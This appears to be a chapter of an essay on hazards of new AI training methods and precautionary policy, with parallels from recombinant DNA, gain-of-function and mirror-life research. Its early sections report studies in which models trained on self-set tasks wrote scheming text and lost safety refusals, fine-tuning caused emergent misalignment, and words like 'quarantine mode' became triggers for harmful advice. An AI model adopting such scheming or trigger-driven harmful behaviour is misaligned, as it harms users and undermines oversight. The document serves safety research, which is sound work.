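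The model received a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle correctly. For setting a puzzle, it received 1 − s, where s was its average success rate on that puzzle, or 0 if it always succeeded or always failed. Setting a puzzle it solved a quarter of the time therefore earned 0.75, and setting one it solved nine times in ten earned 0.1. This pushed the model towards setting puzzles it could solve only occasionally. Starting from a single trivial program, the best model with 7 billion weights gained 5 points on coding tests and 15 on mathematics tests, without training on any mathematics problems.

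The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. In one passage of reasoning, the model described its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment", said they had seen several worrying passages from this model, and asked others to investigate.

One passage shows that the trained model can produce such text, but not how often it does so, whether it would act on it, or whether the self-set tasks were the cause. Llama's pretraining data included a lot of fiction about scheming machines, so the model might have written something similar before the experiment. To find out, researchers could give the same prompts to the original model, the self-trained model and a copy trained for as long on human-written puzzles, then count the worrying passages from each. Zhao and colleagues were still right to publish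 the passage they found, because it gave other researchers something to look for.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran standard safety tests on four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two coding models had refused nearly a third of requests for risky code, but after training they refused 0.6% and 5%. This comparison can't show whether the self-set tasks caused the declines or whether any long training on code would have done the same. Still, a reviewer would have found little to object to in the training tasks, which were puzzles about short programs, and the training didn't reward the models for refusing harmful requests.

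Shao and colleagues saw a similar loss in SEAgent, which operates a computer and plans its own practice tasks. The original agent refused a request to splice a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it complied.

### Learning from use

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that wrote down lessons from earlier programming jobs and read them before starting new ones. After three rounds, it refused 54% of harmful requests, down from 99%.

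Users can also teach a system bad behaviour on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. It had tested Tay with various groups of users but had not prepared for a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts only repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so they are weak evidence about learning. But the testing had a more general limitation because it took place before the public had started to shape what Tay said.

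### Why reading the data does not reveal the hazard

A training step changes the weights to improve the answer to one prompt, but the same weights affect the answers to every other prompt. For a small step on an example x, the output for another input x′ changes by approximately

−η · J(x′) J(x)ᵀ · g(x)

where η is the step size and g(x) is how the error on x changes with the output. J is the matrix used in the subliminal learning proof, calculated for each input. Developers choose the example and the answer they want. They do not choose J(x′) J(x)ᵀ, which determines how far the lesson spreads, and in which direction. It depends on the model's current weights, and therefore on everything the model learned before.

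Characters a model learned about in pretraining may explain why training on insecure code can lead it to give violent advice, an example of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and matched them to web text about villains and domination. If a model already associates hidden sabotage with villains, it can fit thousands of examples of insecure code by becoming more like a villain. That would explain why training on the same code did not cause this misalignment when the user in the examples had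 asked for insecure code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. This probably doesn't account for all of the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, since researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data.

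Whichever explanation is right, a review of the data can miss the hazard. Someone reading the training data of Betley and colleagues would have noticed the insecure code, but could not have inferred that the model would recommend violence. A filter that graded only the assistant's answers would have scored the harmful dataset and the harmless control the same. In the number experiments, the lists contain nothing for a reader to notice, and they have no such effect on a model with different starting weights. When a model sets its own tasks, most of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. Domingues and colleagues also list datasets that caused misalignment even though each example was innocuous, such as separate facts that together imply a particular persona.

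Developers therefore need to test the trained model on subjects far from its training data and compare it with a control. A trial on a small model may not be enough, because training on insecure code had a consistent effect only in the largest open models. Measuring internal features could help, since Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-character feature sometimes rose before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour on those tests, although such repairs can leave misalignment that reappears with particular prompts.

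### Confining bad behaviour to a marked context

Developers could also try to limit in advance how far bad behaviour spreads. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* attempts this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to learn from documents. The researchers added a new, meaningless token to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave in a context marked by this new token and behave well everywhere else. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 pieces of harmful advice with the new token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

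Although misalignment dropped, as described above, harmless features of the training data still carried over. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmful advice written in German kept answering in German. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice, models without inoculation gave misaligned answers nearly every time. Models midtrained on the widest range of misbehaviour stayed close to zero misalignment in every run when the marker was absent, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also covered following format instructions.

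However, the harmful behavior spread beyond the marked context. Telling the fine-tuned model in ordinary words, without the marker, that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%, about the same as with no inoculation. Mentioning a sandbox or a simulation also raised the rate. The same prompts had produced almost no misalignment before the harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning must have turned these words into triggers.

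It is also unclear how much the model learned from what the documents said, because documents about an AI that brings up baking whenever the marker is present also reduced misalignment, though by less. More midtraining data eventually made the results worse. The rate of harmful advice was 26% for a model trained on 300 million tokens of inoculation documents and 38% for one trained the same way on 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that the model learns the descriptions of bad behaviour more readily than the statement that the behaviour belongs only in one context. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one.

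The researchers also knew which stage of training contained the harmful data, so they knew where to put the marker. A developer training on number lists from a misaligned teacher would not know this.

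## The precautionary principle and the case against it

Most of the hazards described so far were discovered only after someone had used the method that caused them. A developer considering a new method therefore has to decide how much caution is reasonable before anyone can prove there is a danger. Environmental regulators have long faced the same decision over chemicals, crops and power stations, and many follow some version of the precautionary principle, often summarized as "better safe than sorry". Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the idea to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ widely in how much they require.

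### Weak and strong forms

The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective protective measures. It does not specify which measures are cost-effective.

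The strong form comes from a three-day meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in an announcement, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity carries the burden of proof.

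Sunstein also reports a finer division by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, which shows how much the choice of version would matter to an AI developer:

- Uncertainty about a harm does not rule out regulation. A company could not refuse a new test merely because its training method had caused no accidents.
- Regulation includes a margin of safety. A developer would stop reinforcement learning well before the point at which answers got worse in earlier runs.
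- People running a possibly very harmful activity must use the best available protective technology, unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. A developer would train every new kind of model in the strongest containment it could build.
- Regulators prohibit such an activity unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk. The developer could not start the training run.

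### The argument for precaution with new training methods

The argument has five premises:

1. A new method can remove an assumption that existing safety tests depend on, so good results on those tests are weak evidence that the method is safe.
2. There is a credible way for the method to cause harm.
3. Some of the possible harm is serious and hard to undo.
4. Proof of the hazard will probably come too late to prevent the harm.
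5. Developers can take measures now that cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

If all five are true, developers should take those measures without waiting for proof.

Experience with recent models, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, strongly supports the claim about tests. There is good evidence of a credible route to harm for reinforcement learning and narrow fine-tuning, where researchers have produced the harm and compared it with controls. Such a route is more speculative for methods that nobody has run at scale.

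A developer can more easily undo harm if it still controls every copy of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Proof of harm can also come early. Researchers found emergent misalignment in cheap fine-tuning experiments, and developers could then test for it in their own products.

The claim about cost is the hardest to settle in general, because the cost varies with the precaution. An extra week of testing delays the work by a week, while abandoning a method gives up everything it would have achieved. The weak form of the principle depends on this claim, since it calls only for cost-effective measures. Supporters of the strong form do not need it, because they hold that the developer must prove the method harmless whatever the cost.

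### Sunstein's objection to the strong form

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts the weak form as sensible but rejects the strong form, which forbids any step that might cause harm until someone proves it safe. He argues that the strong form gives no guidance. Delay and regulation can also cause harm, and nobody can prove that they won't, so the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

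He describes two ways a precaution can cause harm. It can deprive people of benefits, as when long testing keeps a useful drug from patients who need it. It can also replace one risk with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. In a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water, a stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives annually or more than 100. Officials also worried that the expense would drive some households to private wells with even more arsenic.

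Delaying a new training method can also cause harm. The developer usually keeps using the old method, and its hazards remain. If that method is reinforcement learning from human ratings, users continue to face over-optimisation and flattery. If the new method would have helped chemists find a drug sooner, patients wait longer for it. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the developer would have to prove that delay causes none of these harms.

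Sunstein thinks that people overlook such costs because losing what they have bothers them more than missing a gain. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind and neglect the side effects of preventing them. An accident caused by a new model would be easy to picture, but few people would notice a medicine that arrived two years late.

Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that treats all risks alike, but it does not show that the risks of acting and waiting are equal. A developer that postpones a method for three months loses three months of benefits but can still adopt it afterwards, whereas one that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back. People can compare these consequences, and Sunstein wants regulators to consider both.

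He also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. By this standard, the single alarming passage that appeared during Absolute Zero training would justify further tests. The misalignment that repeatedly followed training on bad advice, but not on good advice, would justify telling other developers and changing release tests. Evidence that a method regularly produced sabotage in ordinary use would justify stopping use of the method.

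### Keeping the strong form for catastrophes

Some philosophers answer Sunstein by applying the strong form only to possible catastrophes. Stephen Gardiner developed such a version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin is too cautious for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a worst case that is lower by only 1. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

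- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A large training run with a new method could easily meet the condition about probabilities. It might also have a realistic and unacceptable worst case if the model were highly capable and could act on real computers. A short experiment on a small, isolated model almost certainly would not have such a worst case.

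The condition about gains is harder to meet. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) objects that this condition makes the rule almost trivial, because anyone would give up something they hardly value to avoid a possible catastrophe. Most real disputes arise because the gains are large, and Sunstein expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in health, wealth and safety. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

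However, the gains from one training method are much smaller than the gains from AI as a whole. If a developer gives up latent reasoning but keeps training models that reason in text, it loses only the difference between the two methods. Gardiner's condition is plausible if that difference is a modest saving in computing costs, but it fails if the difference is an ability that no other method provides. The developer therefore needs to compare the new method with its best alternative.

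Other philosophers doubt that a rule of this kind is the right basis for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. In an example from Sunstein's earlier article, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the average loss from the gamble is $19.80. On this view, a developer does not have to claim complete ignorance to justify caution, and can reasonably refuse a bet that looks slightly favourable on average because it carries a small estimated chance of disaster.

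### The proactionary principle

Max More's proactionary principle begins with a presumption in favour of innovation. More based *The Proactionary Principle* largely on discussions at a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to improve human abilities and extend life. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), supporters saw the principle as an answer to people who used precaution to oppose stem cell therapies and longer healthy lives.

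More asks anyone considering a restriction to assess the risks from the available science, not from public perception. They should count the costs of the restriction and the opportunities it would remove, and choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. These requirements are close to the weak precautionary principle and to the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which also calls for proportionate measures and an examination of costs and benefits. More's main conflict is with the Wingspread statement, over the burden of proof. Wikipedia's *Proactionary principle* explains that his first component, freedom to innovate, places that burden on people who propose a restriction.

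Placing the burden of proof on either side doesn't suit a new training method, because the developer cannot prove that it has no unknown hazards, and outsiders cannot prove that it is harmful if they have never been able to run it. It makes more sense to require one side to produce evidence without also requiring it to prove a case. Sunstein cites the argument of Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, that the proponent of an activity is best placed to generate information about it. An AI developer has the checkpoints, training records and computing power, so it should do the testing. The decision can then depend on the results, without a presumption so strong that no result could overturn it.

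Another argument for innovation is that people learn by trying things. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. Researchers similarly discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on harmful examples, and a ban on such training would have left other developers unaware of the danger. But they found it in experiments, before any company encountered it in a widely used product. Learning by doing therefore supports small trials more than large launches.

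### Early safeguards, revised often

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, objects to calls to delay AI development until risk management can provide high assurance of safety, and to calls to delay regulation until people understand the risks better. Either delay could last decades, since other industries took that long to develop mature practices.

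He also explains why those practices are hard to copy. Engineers can estimate a nuclear power station's risk because they focus on a limited set of accidents that would damage the reactor core. Drug trials measure effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. The possible harms from AI are much broader and vaguer, and many involve systems that do not exist yet.

Karnofsky instead proposes that companies introduce imperfect safeguards early and improve them quickly, as they do with products. His example is if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability. When Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it called the framework exploratory and expected to change it substantially. Karnofsky would judge such a framework less by its initial rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether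 the company lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

This approach suits new training methods because a company can add a test as soon as someone discovers a hazard, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. Its main weakness is that companies can improve a safeguard only if they learn that it has failed. Angry users quickly complained about a flattering chatbot, but a model that misbehaves only with prompts resembling its training data could go unnoticed through several revisions of the safeguards. A company can also use revisions to remove a protection that has become inconvenient, so it matters whether the company publishes its reasons for each change. Even frequent revision is too slow if the first failure does irreversible damage.

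### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way to calculate when waiting is worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision is worth less than its average benefits suggest if better information may arrive later. In their example, the owner of natural land can leave it alone and still build on it next year, but building permanently destroys what was there. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving leaves out the value of being able to decide later with more information, which is known as option value.

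An invented example shows how this works for a training method. Suppose the method is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −200 if it is hazardous, and the chance that it is hazardous is 4%. Not using it is worth 0. The average value of going ahead immediately is

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

The developer could first run a test that costs 1, including the cost of the delay. Assume for now that the test never rejects a safe method, and that the developer abandons the method if the test finds a hazard. If the test catches 80% of hazards, only a fifth of the expected loss remains:

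0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 0.2 × 200 − 1 = 7.0

If it catches only 10%, the value is

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 0.9 × 200 − 1 = 1.4

The good test makes the project more than four times as valuable as it would be if it went ahead immediately, and the poor one makes it slightly less valuable. With these numbers, a test has to catch more than 12.5% of hazards to be worth running. A delay improves the odds only if people learn something from it, so a pause such as the one before the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering is more useful if scientists spend it investigating the hazard.

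The value of the test also depends on whether the damage is permanent, and making the damage reversible can do more good than testing. Suppose the developer could detect and reverse the damage so quickly that a hazardous method caused a loss of only 20. Going ahead without the test would then be worth 8.8, while using the good test first would be worth about 8.4.

False alarms reduce the value of testing too. If the good test also rejected half of all safe methods, its value would fall from 7.0 to 2.2. A developer that counts only the hazards a test catches will overlook this loss.

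Without a good test, the decision depends heavily on the 4% estimate. At 5%, going ahead has an average value of −0.5, so a slightly less optimistic estimate reverses the decision. The developer that makes the estimate also has an interest in a low figure. The next table shows the value of each choice for different chances of hazard.

| Choice | 0.5% | 4% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead immediately | 8.95 | 1.6 | −11 | −42.5 |
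| Test that catches 80% | 8.75 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| Test that catches 10% | 8.05 | 1.4 | −10 | −38.5 |
| Do not use the method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test that catches 80% is the best choice whenever the chance of hazard is between about 0.6% and 18%. A developer who is confident that the chance falls within that range doesn't need a precise estimate. The test that catches 10% is never the best choice, because whenever it beats going ahead immediately, not using the method is better still. In a later article, Sunstein recommends a similar break-even calculation when regulators know a range of outcomes but not the probabilities within it.

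If people can't agree on a range, the calculation gives no answer. The share of hazards that a test catches is just as uncertain, because developers usually measure it with hazards they already know about. An 80% success rate on those may be a poor guide to whether the test will catch a hazard that a new method creates. A calculation based on guesses for both numbers can look precise without being informative. The developer can still compare how bad the worst outcomes are and what each option would give up, and it can start with reversible steps.

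### Gradual adoption

A developer can adopt a method partially, using it in some places but not others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied partial adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their mathematical model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot go back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

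Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt a technology that might cause irreversible harm gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement means that each year of delay forgoes more benefit, but it also raises the damage from an irreversible mistake, so it is worth taking longer to find out whether the technology is safe. Private companies adopt too quickly if they do not pay for all the harm they cause, and they may also rush because they fear losing ground to competitors.

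For a training method, gradual adoption could mean using it first on a narrow model that works without network access, then on a coding assistant for a few hundred staff, and only later on a product for the public. This also separates low-stakes uses from high-stakes ones. The approach works less well if problems stay hidden in the early stages, so a year without incidents is reassuring only if the early uses would probably have revealed the hazard. Software also spreads more easily than factory equipment, since a company can put the same model into a dozen products in one day.

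### When precaution blocks a safer method

Existing methods have hazards too, and some new methods are attempts to reduce them. A rule that makes only new methods harder to use could therefore make AI less safe. This objection applies especially to safety training, most of which now happens after pretraining. Later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of safety training, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Two studies from 2026 tried adding safety training at earlier stages.

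In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst into examples of refusals, and in some versions marked harmful text with a special tag. They trained one model on this material from the start. They trained others only on safe text at first and added the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and they trained one on safe text throughout.

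With ordinary text generation, the models that started the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest immediately after pretraining. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, so in this experiment teaching the model about the harm worked better than removing all harmful text, which seems an obvious precaution. Starting from the beginning was best when the researchers used the tag to steer the model away from harmful text as it wrote. Earlier safety training did not noticeably reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for the model that had it from the start and 36.1% for the model that saw only safe text. The models were small and scored low, so the study can't show whether the best starting point would be the same for a much larger one.

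In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning to teach a model to reason about harm the way it reasons about a mathematics problem. They gave the model about 185,000 harmful and ordinary prompts. For each prompt, it wrote a structured document covering the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, and then an explanation leading to an answer. A larger model rejected poor examples, and the original model trained on the rest, which came to about 200 million tokens.

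The researchers then measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how well the models did on general tests:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after | General score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 |

The models mostly kept these safety gains when the researchers fine-tuned them on general data with no safety examples, and they kept much of their safety during reinforcement learning without safety rewards. The gains in general score are less impressive than they look, because the comparison models had only been pretrained and could not yet answer questions reliably. In the fairer comparisons after fine-tuning, the new method still reduced harmful answers more than ordinary safety training did, without lowering general ability. But all these models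 are small, and the safety tests mainly measured whether the model complied with harmful requests.

Safety mid-training is itself a new method in which the model writes much of its own training data. Self-generated tasks reduced refusals in the Absolute Zero experiments, so a reviewer would have good reason to check safety mid-training for unexpected effects. A ban on methods without a safety record would have prevented the safety mid-training experiment, while an automatic exemption for safety research would have removed the reason to look for side effects.

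A common reply to the objection is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The idea is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, rather than slow all technology equally. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, distinguishing technologies that make an existing system safer, defend people against it or replace it with something less risky. A funder could apply this to AI by paying for trials of safety mid-training before trials of latent reasoning, or a developer could give safety methods earlier access to computing power and reviewers.

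It is often hard to decide which methods should have priority. Safety mid-training also improved general ability, so a company could use it mainly to build more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful answers and made chatbots popular products. Developers have an incentive to describe whatever they want to build as safety work, and even those who are sincere may be wrong about its effects.

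A developer can avoid some of these disputes by comparing each new method with the one it would replace, using the same tests on models of the same size. A safety method would then have to do better than current practice, but it would not have to meet a standard of harmlessness that current practice also fails. The tests should cover side effects as well as the intended benefit. Trials on models with a few billion weights are cheap enough for many researchers to run, although some hazards, as with insecure code, may show up reliably only in much larger models.

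## How biology, medicine and weapons testing handled new methods

Biologists, drug developers and weapons designers have all had to decide how to use a new method before they could measure its dangers. Their experience shows how well various precautions worked, although each field differs from AI training in ways that limit the comparison.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually copied the resulting recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. In July 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics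 or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might end some worthwhile research.

Nobody could enforce this request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium and that it was the first voluntary one in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium.

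Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of all exhaust air and waste.

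The participants relied even more on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected these to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but wanted researchers to test the weakened strains rigorously before trusting them. They put off some experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as researchers learned more.

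The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected American research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Johnson (1982) notes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply.

The recombinant DNA guidelines proved harder to change than to write. Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. They had no procedure for amendment, so they barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. Opponents went to court, in one case to try to block an experiment designed to measure the risk.

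The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, allowed regular changes after public notice and an open meeting. In 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and in 1981 it exempted research with that strain. By 1982, Johnson reports, many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. The NIH advisory committee still voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

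An AI developer can copy the practice of starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in. It should also decide at the start who can change the rules and what evidence they need. NIH did not do this, and researchers lost more time as a result than they lost to the moratorium.

NIH's method of enforcement would work less well for AI. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, but AI companies pay for their own training runs. Recombinant DNA had no practical applications in 1975, so a delay cost nobody any sales. AI developers also lack a good equivalent of the weakened bacterium. A small model is safer to experiment on, but it may not show the hazard, and in some of the insecure-code experiments small models did not.

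### Criticism of Asilomar

Historians and policy scholars, among them Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, have criticised Asilomar as narrow and self-interested. The organisers focused mainly on the danger of accidental release from a laboratory, a problem molecular biologists felt able to solve. They left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. The scientists also wrote their own rules, which made it less likely that someone else would impose stricter ones.

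Fredrickson's account supports some of this, although he defends the scientists. Many of them resented his decision to hold a public hearing on the draft guidelines. They rejected nearly all control by their own institutions, and in 1977 and 1978 they lobbied Congress against new laws. Members of that Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and none became law.

Asilomar's defenders reply that the organisers had only a few days to make an urgent decision about the moratorium. A debate about weapons and human genetics would probably have ended without agreement on anything. The scientists also gave up experiments they wanted to do, which suggests they were not acting out of self-interest. Fredrickson calls the beginnings honourable and argues that uncertainty about risk is a compelling reason for caution. NIH later brought in outsiders. In December 1978 it added 14 members to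 its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of narrowness, because sincere experts can still overlook what lies outside their training. Fredrickson regretted the absence of specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12 could be turned into an epidemic germ. Their advice would probably have made the rules looser. Outside reviewers may likewise find some of an AI company's precautions unnecessary, which is relevant to companies that worry about reviewers slowing them down.

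### Research that alters dangerous viruses

The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 did so at a later stage of the research than Berg's committee had. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. The teams wanted to know whether viruses in nature could gain the same ability. A US advisory board recommended leaving important details out of the published papers.

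In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they extended to about a year. When the pause began, the viruses existed and the papers were awaiting publication. The pause gave governments time to review laboratory rules, but it could not settle whether anyone should have done the experiments. The board later dropped its objection to revised versions of the papers, and journals published both in 2012.

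Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories revived the dispute in 2014. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily, then exempted some because they were useful for public health.

During the funding pause, a consulting firm assessed the research's risks and benefits for the government. The firm could compare some experiments with others, but it struggled to estimate the overall chance of a pandemic, partly because laboratories kept poor records of human error. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced special reviews for the riskiest projects. Only a handful of projects went through review in the following years. Critics complained that the criteria were vague and that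 funding agencies had too much freedom in choosing which projects to refer.

The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, and the rules were still unsettled at the start of 2026.

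Little money depended on the experiments, so commercial pressure cannot explain why this took so long. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of defining which experiments the rules should cover. Biologists change what viruses can do for many ordinary reasons, including making vaccines, so a broad rule covers harmless work and a narrow one leaves room for argument about what it includes. The same problem arises in writing rules for new AI training methods.

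Funding rules also don't cover privately funded work, which is a much greater weakness in AI. A published experiment on a virus can't be withdrawn, but repeating it takes skilled people and a suitable laboratory. In AI, someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it.

### Mirror life

Biologists warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

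Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain why creating mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, could be disastrous. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly or not at all to mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. The mirror bacteria could therefore spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody has tested this, and the researchers call their analysis uncertain, but they could not rule out irreversible harm across many ecosystems.

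The warning carried weight partly because most of the 38 scientists who gave it had been sceptical at first, and some had regarded creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Two of them estimated in Think Global Health that building such organisms would take 10 to 30 years. Another, James Smith, mentioned cost estimates of $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that the containment methods Asilomar had relied on were inadequate for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it fairly easily once the bacterium existed. No country could spread countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics throughout the environment.

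They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They also proposed stopping some of the intermediate steps, including making a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on work with individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs, and they supported most research on synthetic cells. The case for a strong form of the precautionary principle is unusually good here because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, so society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria.

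Scientists have broadly supported the main recommendation since then. Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 issued a statement against creating mirror life. At further meetings that year, including ones in Paris and Manchester, researchers largely agreed that no one should create a mirror organism but disagreed about which earlier steps to restrict. One dispute concerned the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins much easier to produce but would also bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. None of these agreements is legally binding.

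The example shows AI researchers a way around Collingridge's dilemma, because people examined a hazard while it was still easy to change course. It also shows how to restrict a dangerous goal without stopping the whole field.

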